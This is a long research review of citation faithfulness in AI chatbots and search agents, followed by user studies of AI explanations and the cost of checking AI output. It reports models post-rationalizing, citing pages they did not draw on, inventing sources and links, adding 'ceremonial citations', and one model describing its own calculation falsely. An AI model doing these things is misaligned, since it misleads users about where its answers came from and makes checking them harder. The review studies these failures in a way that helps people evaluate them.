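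A citation shows what supports a statement, but not how the system produced it. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given two passages, one stating that the capital is Berlin and another about Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the first passage, the citation is correct because the passage supports the answer. The citation is faithful only if the passage also helped produce the answer. A language model hardly needs a passage to name the capital of Germany, so it may have answered from memory and then picked a passage that matched, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The reader can't tell which happened, because the answer and the link look the same in both cases.

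To look for post-rationalization, the researchers tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added each one to the end of a different document. Then they asked the question again with the altered document among the passages. The added phrase doesn't support any claim by itself, so a model that cites the altered document is probably just matching words.

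The model repeated its earlier statement in 63% to 70% of cases. When it did, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the researchers had chosen that document at random, 57% if the document was relevant to the question but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

The 57% figure is how often the model cited a document with a planted phrase. It doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, although the paper's summary presents it as evidence that up to 57% of them are. The model may also have had some reason to cite the planted text, since a passage about large penguins that ends in "Emperor penguin" looks a little like an answer. The experiment does establish that a matching phrase is often enough to attract a citation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), which looked at a model's internal calculations, also found that the model's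 decisions to cite relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether a passage mentions the same person or thing.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with an added control and estimated that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. None was more faithful than the model they were trained from, and one was slightly less so. This is to be expected, since a correct answer earns the same reward whether it came from a source or from the model's memory.

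*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested where a model's answers came from by changing the answer in every passage that contained it. If the model still gave the original answer, it must have come from training, because none of the passages supported it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did this for 35 of its 425 claims and cited a source for all 35. It cited a source for 96% of the claims that did come from the passages. Users therefore can't tell from a citation whether a claim came from the passages or from training.

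How much this matters depends on what the user wants. If the man opens the link and finds the same warning in a reliable drug leaflet, he has verified it, however the model produced it. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about legal and medical questions, where the documents may be too complex for a simple check. Someone who only counts the links also runs a risk, because a model that generates an answer first and then searches for sources to support it will tend to find pages that agree. Three links in agreement may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem.

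The list of links isn't a full record of what the chatbot read, either. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites an audit by Strauss and colleagues that distinguishes the pages a chatbot apparently visited from those it cited.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers often measure citations with two fractions that Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*:

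citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements about the world

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Suppose the chatbot's reply about ibuprofen contains ten statements and twelve citations. Seven statements have full support, and each of their nine citations supports the statement it's attached to. Two others have three citations between them, none of which supports its statement, and the last statement has no citation. Recall is 7/10, or 70%, and precision is 9/12, or 75%.

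A reply needs both high precision and high recall. Linking every sentence to every page on the web would give high recall but very low precision, while a reply with ten statements and one good citation would have 100% precision but only 10% recall.

For Liu and colleagues, a citation that supports part of a sentence counts as supporting only if the sentence's citations together support all of it. In their example, a sentence states that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites a different page for each benefit. Both citations count. If the page on cholesterol were missing, the other citation would not count.

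Neither fraction measures whether a statement is true, since the cited page may be wrong. Both also count every statement equally, so a recall of 70% gives little reassurance if one of the three unsupported statements in the man's reply is about how many tablets he can safely take.

Liu and colleagues collected answers to 1,450 queries from each of four AI search engines in February and March 2023, and had people judge them. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision 74.5%. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suggest that some engines copied closely from the pages they cited, which made their sentences easy to support but not always relevant to the question. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models behind such engines have since been replaced. Later audits used different questions and counting methods,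 so comparing their figures with 51.5% would not show whether citations have improved.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the user's purpose. We can also ask whether the answer left out a source that would have changed it.

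### Sources that don't exist

In 2023 a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for citing cases in a brief that ChatGPT had made up. Chatbots can now search the web, but they still invent sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten models and research agents, mostly from 2025. It counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy.

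Between 3% and 13% of the links were invented, depending on the system, and between 5% and 18% were dead for any reason. The deep research version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of invented links and gave about 113 links per question, so a typical report would contain about 15 invented ones. Some of these pages may have existed, however, because the archive is incomplete. In a second set of questions, written by experts in 32 fields, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on health were dead, compared with 4.0% on mathematics.

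Invented sources are probably the easiest failure to fix, because a program can test a link without understanding the page. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell below 1% for all three, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. It also can't check whether a page that opens is relevant to the claim.

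### Real sources that don't support the claim

The study closest to the man's situation is *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested seven models on 800 questions and used an automated system, SourceCheckup, to compare the statements in the medical answers with the sources cited for them. Doctors independently confirmed the system's results. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained something that the cited sources didn't support, and some answers contradicted their sources.

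For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, but only about half of the answers contained such a statement. If the unsupported statements had been spread at random, an answer with ten statements would have had only about a 3% chance of containing none. Unless most answers were very short, the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of them. A reader who finds that one linked page doesn't contain the claim has reason to distrust the rest of that answer too.

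The largest study of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers collected in May and June 2025 from the free versions of four assistants. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers, such as a missing source or one that didn't contain the claim. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, the cited sources lacked many of the numbers in the answer. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described some links as "ceremonial citations", added to create an impression of thorough research.

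Gemini accounted for much of the total. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini often attributed claims to the broadcaster but gave no link, or linked to somebody else. The study's wording may partly explain this, because its questions began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Users who don't name a preferred source might see the problem less often.

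The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), puts the rate of misrepresentation at 45% in its headline, but that figure counts answers with any significant problem, including missing links. Major accuracy problems affected 20% of answers. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in a smaller BBC study earlier in 2025 to 37% in the EBU study. There seems to have been no later round. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in the trade publication Advanced Television in July 2026, still gave the October 2025 figures.

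In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents that search the web and write cited reports. A program checked whether each link opened. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
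|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only glances at the linked pages would see that nearly all of them open and most are on topic. They would find the failures in the last column only by looking for the specific fact on each page.

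Two models' citations became less reliable when the models were allowed to search more. When GPT-5.4 could use its search tools only twice, the cited pages supported 78.6% of its claims. With up to 150 uses, they supported 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. The links still opened and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources.

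These figures may make the citations look somewhat worse than they are. The judge failed a claim whenever it was uncertain, and the researchers checked only 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. Their software also applied a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence that had no link of its own, so it may have tested pages against claims they weren't meant to support. But the method was the same for every model, so it doesn't easily explain why Claude Opus 4.5 scored so much higher than GPT-5 Mini.

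An answer can also be right when its links don't support it. *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, from The Decoder, describes an analysis that the start-up Oumi did for the New York Times. Oumi examined 4,326 Google searches to test AI Overviews, the generated answers shown above the search results. When Google switched from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3, the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. But among the correct answers, the share that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google objected that the study has "serious holes". If the figures are right, answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% of the total to about 40%, so users were less able to confirm correct answers from the links.

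### Weak sources

A cited page can fully support a claim and still be unreliable. In the BBC/EBU study, Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports, and Perplexity used a satirical column to explain why people hate Tesla, without mentioning that the column was satire. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech website that the army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation, according to the Czech broadcaster ČRo. The Decoder reports that among the 5,380 sources Google cited in Oumi's analysis, Facebook was the second most common and Reddit the fourth. Some companies also publish pages hoping that chatbots will cite them.

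A language model may also have written the cited page. If the man checks the chatbot's warning against such a page, he may find the same mistake in both places, because similar models learn from similar text. The page would support the claim without being independent evidence for it.

Allaham and Diakopoulos measured how often chatbots cite AI-written pages. The chatbots' answers to 712 questions cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers' software could read the text of 19,154. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 3,056 of these, or about 16%. The rate was about 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT. Health had the highest share of any topic, at 16.3% of all the pages cited.

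The 16% figure depends on the accuracy of the detector, Pangram. It made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 by recent AI models. The researchers then tested it on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. Assuming AI wrote all 105, Pangram missed about 31% of them. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages the chatbots cited, and never flagged human writing by mistake, the true share would be about 23%. This estimate is very rough because the seven sites published news, lifestyle and similar articles, while the chatbots also cited government sites and scientific journals.

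There could be errors in the other direction too. The 200 human texts all dated from before 2022, when few authors could have asked a chatbot to correct their grammar. Many can now, and Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge that they can't separate pages edited this way from ones that AI wrote from scratch. They checked 200 of the flagged pages for a statement about AI use and found none, so they had no independent confirmation. The 27% of pages that their software couldn't read, which included PDFs and videos, may also differ from the rest.

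A flagged page may still be reliable. Some of the flagged pages were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, and the audit didn't test whether they were accurate. Another 28 came from a site whose homepage describes it as an "AI-powered research tool" and includes the line "Accuracy is hard." The man would probably want to treat these two sources differently, but a list of links doesn't help him do so.

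### Sources left out

An answer whose citations all hold can still mislead if it omits a source that would have changed it. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. The journalist who rated the answer pointed out that these sites don't mention the two constitutional changes that allowed him to stay in office. An answer like this could score 100% on citation recall and precision, because both measures compare statements only with the pages the chatbot cited.

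The same thing could happen with medical advice. Suppose the chatbot replied that an occasional ibuprofen is fine and cited a page written for healthy adults. The page might support every word, but the man takes lisinopril and would need the page about the kidney risks of combining the two drugs. The system may have ranked that page sixth and given the model only the top five. Or the model may have generated its answer first and then cited only pages that supported it.

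The audits of links can't measure how often this happens, because they start from the sources the chatbot cited. The BBC/EBU study comes closest because its journalists also rated whether an answer gave enough context for a non-expert. They found significant problems in 14% of answers. To rate this, the journalists had to know the subject well enough to notice what was missing, which is hard for someone who needed to ask the question.

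A missing source can also lead a chatbot to a false conclusion. The Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website and concluded that GPB had said he hadn't, though GPB had made no such claim.

Asking a second service may turn up pages that the first left out. *From Prompt to Recommendation* cites an audit in which Grossman and colleagues found that Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini had few sources in common, even though all three belong to Google.

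## What explanations do to non-experts' understanding and decisions

People who read an explanation may wrongly believe they understand the system, so researchers who test explanations on people measure several outcomes. Perceived understanding is how well people think they understand the system, which they usually rate on a scale. Actual understanding is what they can do with the explanation, such as predict the system's next output. Trust is their confidence in the system, which researchers measure with ratings or infer from how often people follow its advice. Decision quality is how often people reach the right answer.

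An explanation can improve a person's trust, understanding or performance and leave the others unchanged or worse. A refused loan applicant who gets a clear letter about her income and savings may feel well informed and accept the bank's decision, but still not know whether saving more would get her a loan. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies whose results were often inconsistent on all three.

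### How much explanations improve decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of decision quality that combines 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants chose between fixed options, and researchers counted how often they were right. Some studies compared people who saw an AI's answer and an explanation with people who had no help. Others compared them with people who saw only the AI's answer, which isolates the effect of the explanation.

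| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

The first row covers about 4,600 participants and the second about 7,700. The effects are standardised, so that results from different tasks can be combined:

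effect = (average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people in the same group differ from one another. Suppose that loan officers who see only a tool's recommendations get 70 out of 100 decisions right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. An effect of 0.09 would raise the average to 70.9. If results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen officer with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen officer without them about 52.5% of the time. For an effect of 0.52, the figure would be about 64%. Most of the benefit in the first row therefore seems to come from the AI's answer rather than the explanation. Still, with an effect of 0.09, a lender that decides on a million applications a year would get about 9,000 more right.

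Even 0.09 may overstate the effect. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on weaknesses such as poorly documented random assignment and selective reporting. The effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. A small benefit remains possible, because the interval still reaches 0.15, but a large average benefit looks unlikely.

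No type of explanation was reliably better than the others. The effect was 0.11 for factor scores, 0.07 for showing similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect for factor scores differed significantly from zero, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. Results also varied between studies, although much of the variation came from five unusual studies. Removing them left the effect at 0.10.

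The analysis covers only accuracy in choosing between options. It leaves out estimates such as house prices, and it doesn't measure how long people took, what they learned or whether they trusted the AI at the right times.

### Persuasion that looks like better judgement

An increase in accuracy doesn't show that people got better at telling good advice from bad. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in earlier studies where explanations had helped, the AI alone was more accurate than people using it. In one of these studies, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time by themselves and 74.6% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so they would have been right more often if they had always agreed with it.

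A calculation shows how this can flatter explanations. Suppose a tool gives the right recommendation on 80 of 100 loan applications, and an officer follows 70% of its recommendations without being able to tell the right ones from the wrong ones. He gets 56 decisions right by following the tool and 6 by overruling it, or 62 in total. Now the bank adds explanations that make every recommendation more convincing, and he follows 80% of them. He gets 64 + 4 = 68 right. In symbols,

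accuracy = a · r + (1 − a) · (1 − r)

where a is the share of recommendations that are right and r is the share he follows. If a is above one half, accuracy rises with r, however blindly he follows. His results have improved, but he now catches only 4 of the tool's 20 mistakes instead of 6. Haag's 0.09 could include gains of this kind, since accuracy figures don't show how people achieved them.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that each could make up for the other's mistakes. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations often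 raised participants' accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out.

One of the beer reviews shows how this overreliance can happen. The software had highlighted a positive first sentence, and a reader who stopped there would have missed the negative ending. In a pilot study, people followed wrong answers less often when the software also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. The researchers then tried highlighting both sides only when the AI was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve the final decisions.

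Later studies only partly support the finding. The extra reliance Röber and colleagues found with interval counterfactuals may or may not have been misplaced. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) found no increase in how much advice people accepted. Sixteen nurses and ward managers reviewed six suggested changes to a shift schedule with explanations and six without. They accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and were about equally confident in both cases.

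Eye tracking did show that explanations drew participants' attention away from the schedule itself. The typical share of viewing time spent on the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. Some of this was inevitable because the explanations added text beside the suggestions, but the schedule is where participants would have noticed that a suggestion was bad. The experiment had only 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on acceptance. All of them were professionals, so it provides little evidence about laypeople.

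Explanations can cause overreliance, but they don't always. Much may depend on whether an explanation directs people to something they can check. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites experiments in which heatmaps helped factory inspectors find defects. A heatmap marks the part of a circuit board that the model flags as possibly defective, so an inspector can check it.

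### When people can see the whole model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people have fewer problems with an interpretable model, since they can see how it arrives at its output. In the study, 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model multiplied facts about an apartment by weights and added up the results. It used either two facts or eight, and some participants saw the weights while others saw only the predicted price. Every participant saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation of the model could explain any difference between the groups.

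Participants who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at predicting its output, so their actual understanding had improved, but their decisions had not. They didn't follow the model more closely than other participants did, although it was more accurate than they were. They were also worse at correcting the model when it made a large mistake. In the first experiment, the model greatly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and participants who saw the weights were less likely to lower the price.

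The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. In a later experiment they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. In another experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Both results fit the idea of information overload. When the researchers went back over their first two experiments, they found that people who saw the weights of all eight facts had done worst on several measures.

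Haag's analysis can't confirm or refute this, because it excludes price estimates and most of its studies used post-hoc explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites an experiment with 100 people in which larger explanations slowed them down and left them less satisfied, but it didn't test whether they overlooked mistakes. For lending, the finding matters most to the officer deciding whether to overrule a score. Seeing every line of a points table may not help him notice that an applicant is unusual, and he might do better to form his own view of the file first.

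### Feeling that one understands

The gap between perceived and actual understanding is a particular concern now that language models can write fluent explanations of almost anything. Truss and colleagues showed 128 people seven charts of the kind data scientists use to explain models, including SHAP and LIME charts. Each person saw every chart both with and without a text by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol that described how to read the chart and what it meant in this case. They then used a five-point scale to rate whether they understood how the model the chart explained worked and whether they trusted its prediction.

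The texts raised average perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Both increases were statistically significant, and perceived understanding rose for every chart. People whose perceived understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust, and the rise in perceived understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust. However, the researchers did not manipulate perceived understanding separately, so they can't be sure that it caused the increase in trust.

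They also didn't test whether people understood the charts, by having them answer questions, spot a wrong prediction or decide whether to follow one. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have helped people understand or may only have made them feel that they did. The texts may also have persuaded people to trust the charts, because the researchers had instructed the language model to end each text with how the chart helps real users. In the text about the circuit board heatmap, participants read that such heatmaps had made inspectors much more accurate. That claim would raise most people's trust whether or not they could read the chart.

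Psychologists call overestimating one's own understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil. Participants first rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings than at first. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

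One reason may be that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone with a new Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" and means how to connect a phone, not how short-range radio works. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI. Both could apply to the man who asked about ibuprofen. He can get the chatbot to answer any follow-up question, and he could easily mistake that for understanding how it reached its warning.

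AI explanations can produce the same illusion. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a model after reading explanations of its decisions, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. The applicant could adapt Rozenblit and Keil's method to check her own understanding before she acts on the bank's letter. If she tried to write down what would happen to her score if her savings doubled, she would probably notice that she doesn't know.

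### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can mislead people who draw conclusions it doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They used models simple enough to guarantee accurate explanations, so any mistake had to come from how people read the explanations.

The study's 200 British participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw four explanations of models that predict the risk of a disease. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement true or false, but not the other. For example, a chart of how important each measurement is to a model doesn't show whether a higher insulin level would raise or lower the predicted risk.

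People did fairly well on the statements that the explanations settled. They were right 85% of the time with a chart of how the prediction changes with two measurements, 68% with a chart of important measurements, 53% with a counterfactual and 50% with the complete model. The last figure suggests that publishing a simple model may not be enough for people to understand it. On the statements that the explanations left open, people did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% recognised that they couldn't tell, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

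Participants found the two charts easier than the counterfactual and misread them more often, which fits the researchers' conclusion that the easiest explanations are the most misleading. But participants misread the complete model about as often as the charts, although they found it hard, so ease alone can't explain the misreadings. For the chart of important measurements and the complete model, people who misread the explanation were more confident than people who recognised its limits.

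*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), by three of the same researchers, then examined how people reach such conclusions. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about Alex, a fictional applicant for a higher credit card limit. They showed each person factor scores, a counterfactual and a set of curves, each showing how Alex's result would change if one fact in his file varied and the others stayed the same.

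All nine correctly read what each explanation showed. When they needed something it didn't show, they seldom noticed and instead filled the gap with an assumption:

- Four used the factor scores to work out which way to change a fact. One of them reasoned that some facts had counted against Alex, so "their values were low and we need to increase them".
- Seven assumed that the facts in the counterfactual, which were only the ones to change, were also the most important.
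- All nine took the steepness or shape of a curve as a sign of how important the fact was.
- All nine expected the trends in Alex's curves to hold for other applicants.

In the earlier loan example, the first assumption would have misled the woman under model C, because building up her savings would have lowered her score. The last assumption is just as risky. Alex's score came from a neural network, so a friend with a different file might lose points from the same change that would help Alex.

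### Whether more explanation corrects the mistake

To supply the missing information, Xuan and colleagues put all three of Alex's explanations on one screen. Together, the explanations answered every question, but most people stayed with the one they liked best. One participant had wrongly inferred the importance of each fact from the curves. When the factor scores seemed to agree, the participant took this as proof that the curves were the right place to look. Another couldn't make sense of the factor scores and ignored them.

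The researchers next let people question a chatbot that picked a suitable explanation for each question. This made the right information easier to find, but people often kept their earlier misreadings. One person still treated the facts in the counterfactual as the important ones after reading about factor scores. The chatbot had answered the question without mentioning that the first explanation didn't contain the answer.

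They therefore built a version that first tells people what their explanation can't show, and why, and then gives them one that can. They tested it on 316 people, who saw either factor scores or curves. Two groups discussed two sample applicants with a chatbot, and everyone then answered questions about two new applicants without it. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions for which people correctly chose "cannot tell from this explanation".

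| What people had beforehand | Factor scores | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation and a short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that pointed out what the explanation can't show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| A chatbot that also supplied the missing information | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People might have scored better because they learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. That is unlikely to be the only reason, because people with the full chatbot also did better on questions that the explanation did answer. But the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study and had to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant, which few people would do with a letter from a bank. The larger experiment had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so the only evidence that ordinary dialogue fails to correct misreadings comes from the nine interviews.

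Even with the best version, people misjudged more than a third of the unanswerable questions. People with the full chatbot recognised the limits of an explanation more than twice as often as people with only a note, but ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not differ significantly between the groups. A bank that asked its customers whether its letters were easy to understand could therefore miss most of their misunderstandings.

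### What explanations are for

A defender of explanations could object that these experiments mostly test the wrong thing. Haag's figure of 0.09 applies to people who make a decision with an AI's help. The woman who was refused a loan doesn't make the decision, so an explanation can't help her decide more accurately. She may want one because being refused without a reason is demeaning, because she wants to dispute the refusal, or because she wants to learn how lending works. Bansal and colleagues also mention teaching and legal duties as reasons to explain, and the ICO's guidance includes the chance to challenge a decision among the purposes of an explanation.

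The objection is a good one, and the meta-analysis provides no evidence against it. The meta-analysis excludes studies that gave people explanations only after a task, to help them with the next one, and Haag cites work suggesting that counterfactuals may suit learning better than quick choices. An explanation that doesn't make a loan officer more accurate could still teach a new officer what to look for. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to test people after taking the tool away.

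Whether an explanation respects a person's dignity is harder to test. People may be owed reasons even if the reasons change nothing, much as a defendant is owed them when the verdict is plainly right. This argument supports giving people the true reasons. If a bank sent an applicant a plausible letter citing debts she doesn't have, she might feel respected for as long as she believed it, so satisfaction ratings can't show whether the bank treated her properly.

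If the applicant wants to dispute the refusal, actual understanding matters more to her than to the officer, because she has to find the mistake herself. Suppose the bank recorded her income wrongly, but her letter shows savings with the largest negative score. If she concludes that she needs to save more, she may save for a year when she could have asked the bank to correct one number.

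## Whether users check, and what makes checking possible

The woman who was refused a loan has to find any mistake in her file herself, and the man with back pain has to decide whether to believe his chatbot. Both need to check something, and most explanations don't help them do it. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) suggests this is why explanations have done so little to improve people's decisions. It argues that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. By "helps", it means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Haag's meta-analysis used a lower standard, that people decide better with an explanation than with only the AI's answer.

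Their main example is an AI that reports that a maze has a way out. To check this without help, a person has to solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it goes through a wall. The person can then accept the good paths and solve only the mazes where the AI failed, so the two together can do better than the person alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

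The same kind of explanation can be enough to check one answer but not another. If a system highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives Albert Einstein's birthplace, the user can check the answer by reading that sentence. One highlighted sentence from a film review doesn't establish whether the reviewer liked the film, because the next paragraph may contradict it. Factor scores usually aren't enough either. A loan officer who reads that savings counted for −17.5 points still doesn't know whether the applicant would repay.

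On this view, it matters little whether the explanation of a single decision is faithful. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added two numbers, but the method it described was still a good way to check the sum.

Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five of them the explanation allowed verification, and in all five people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known, so the table illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

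### Apparent exceptions

The three exceptions are weak. Two are the review and logic tasks of Bansal and colleagues, and the third is a test with images. In all three, people also beat the AI when they saw only its answer and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

An explanation can help by exposing a mistake, even if it doesn't let the user verify the answer. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to ignore the diagnosis, although the highlight doesn't show whether the patient has cancer. Fok and Weld accept that explanations have sometimes improved decisions this way when the errors were blatant, but they expect it to be rare because models often make mistakes for believable reasons. A model can also be right for a bad reason, in which case the doctor throws out a correct diagnosis. A doctor who rightly rejects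 the model's answer still has to find the correct one from scratch.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found something similar with a chatbot. When its explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, people still accepted the answer 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. In one case the chatbot claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. This fits the theory better than it first seems to, since a reader can check the answer by dividing one number by the other.

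People and AI can also do better together without explanations, by dividing the work. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind tested this on the task of judging whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of several human raters was right 80.6% of the time. Using the human verdict for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least sure raised accuracy to 89.3%. This doesn't refute the theory, which is about explanations, but an organisation that wants fewer errors has options other than explaining each output.

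### What a check costs

People often skip checks they could make. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) explains this as a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If checking takes about as much work as doing the task themselves, many will accept the AI's answer.

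Five studies with 731 people tested this using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the correct one 80% of the time. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, the path led people to accept fewer wrong answers. It saved a lot of work in those mazes, whereas a small maze is easy enough to solve without it.

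The researchers then gave the same information in words ("left, up, right"). People had to trace the path onto the maze step by step, and they accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but the group was too small to show that nobody ever would.

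People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, people could give up some pay to see the path, and they gave up more when the maze was harder or the path was easier to read.

The mazes suited the theory unusually well because each had one right answer, the explanations always showed the AI's mistakes, and some participants enjoyed the puzzles. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether the results hold when the stakes are high or when nobody can say what the correct answer is. They also distinguish their maze paths from SHAP scores, which may not show whether a model was right.

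A small calculation shows how quickly a check can become too expensive. Checking is worth the time if

c < p · d · L

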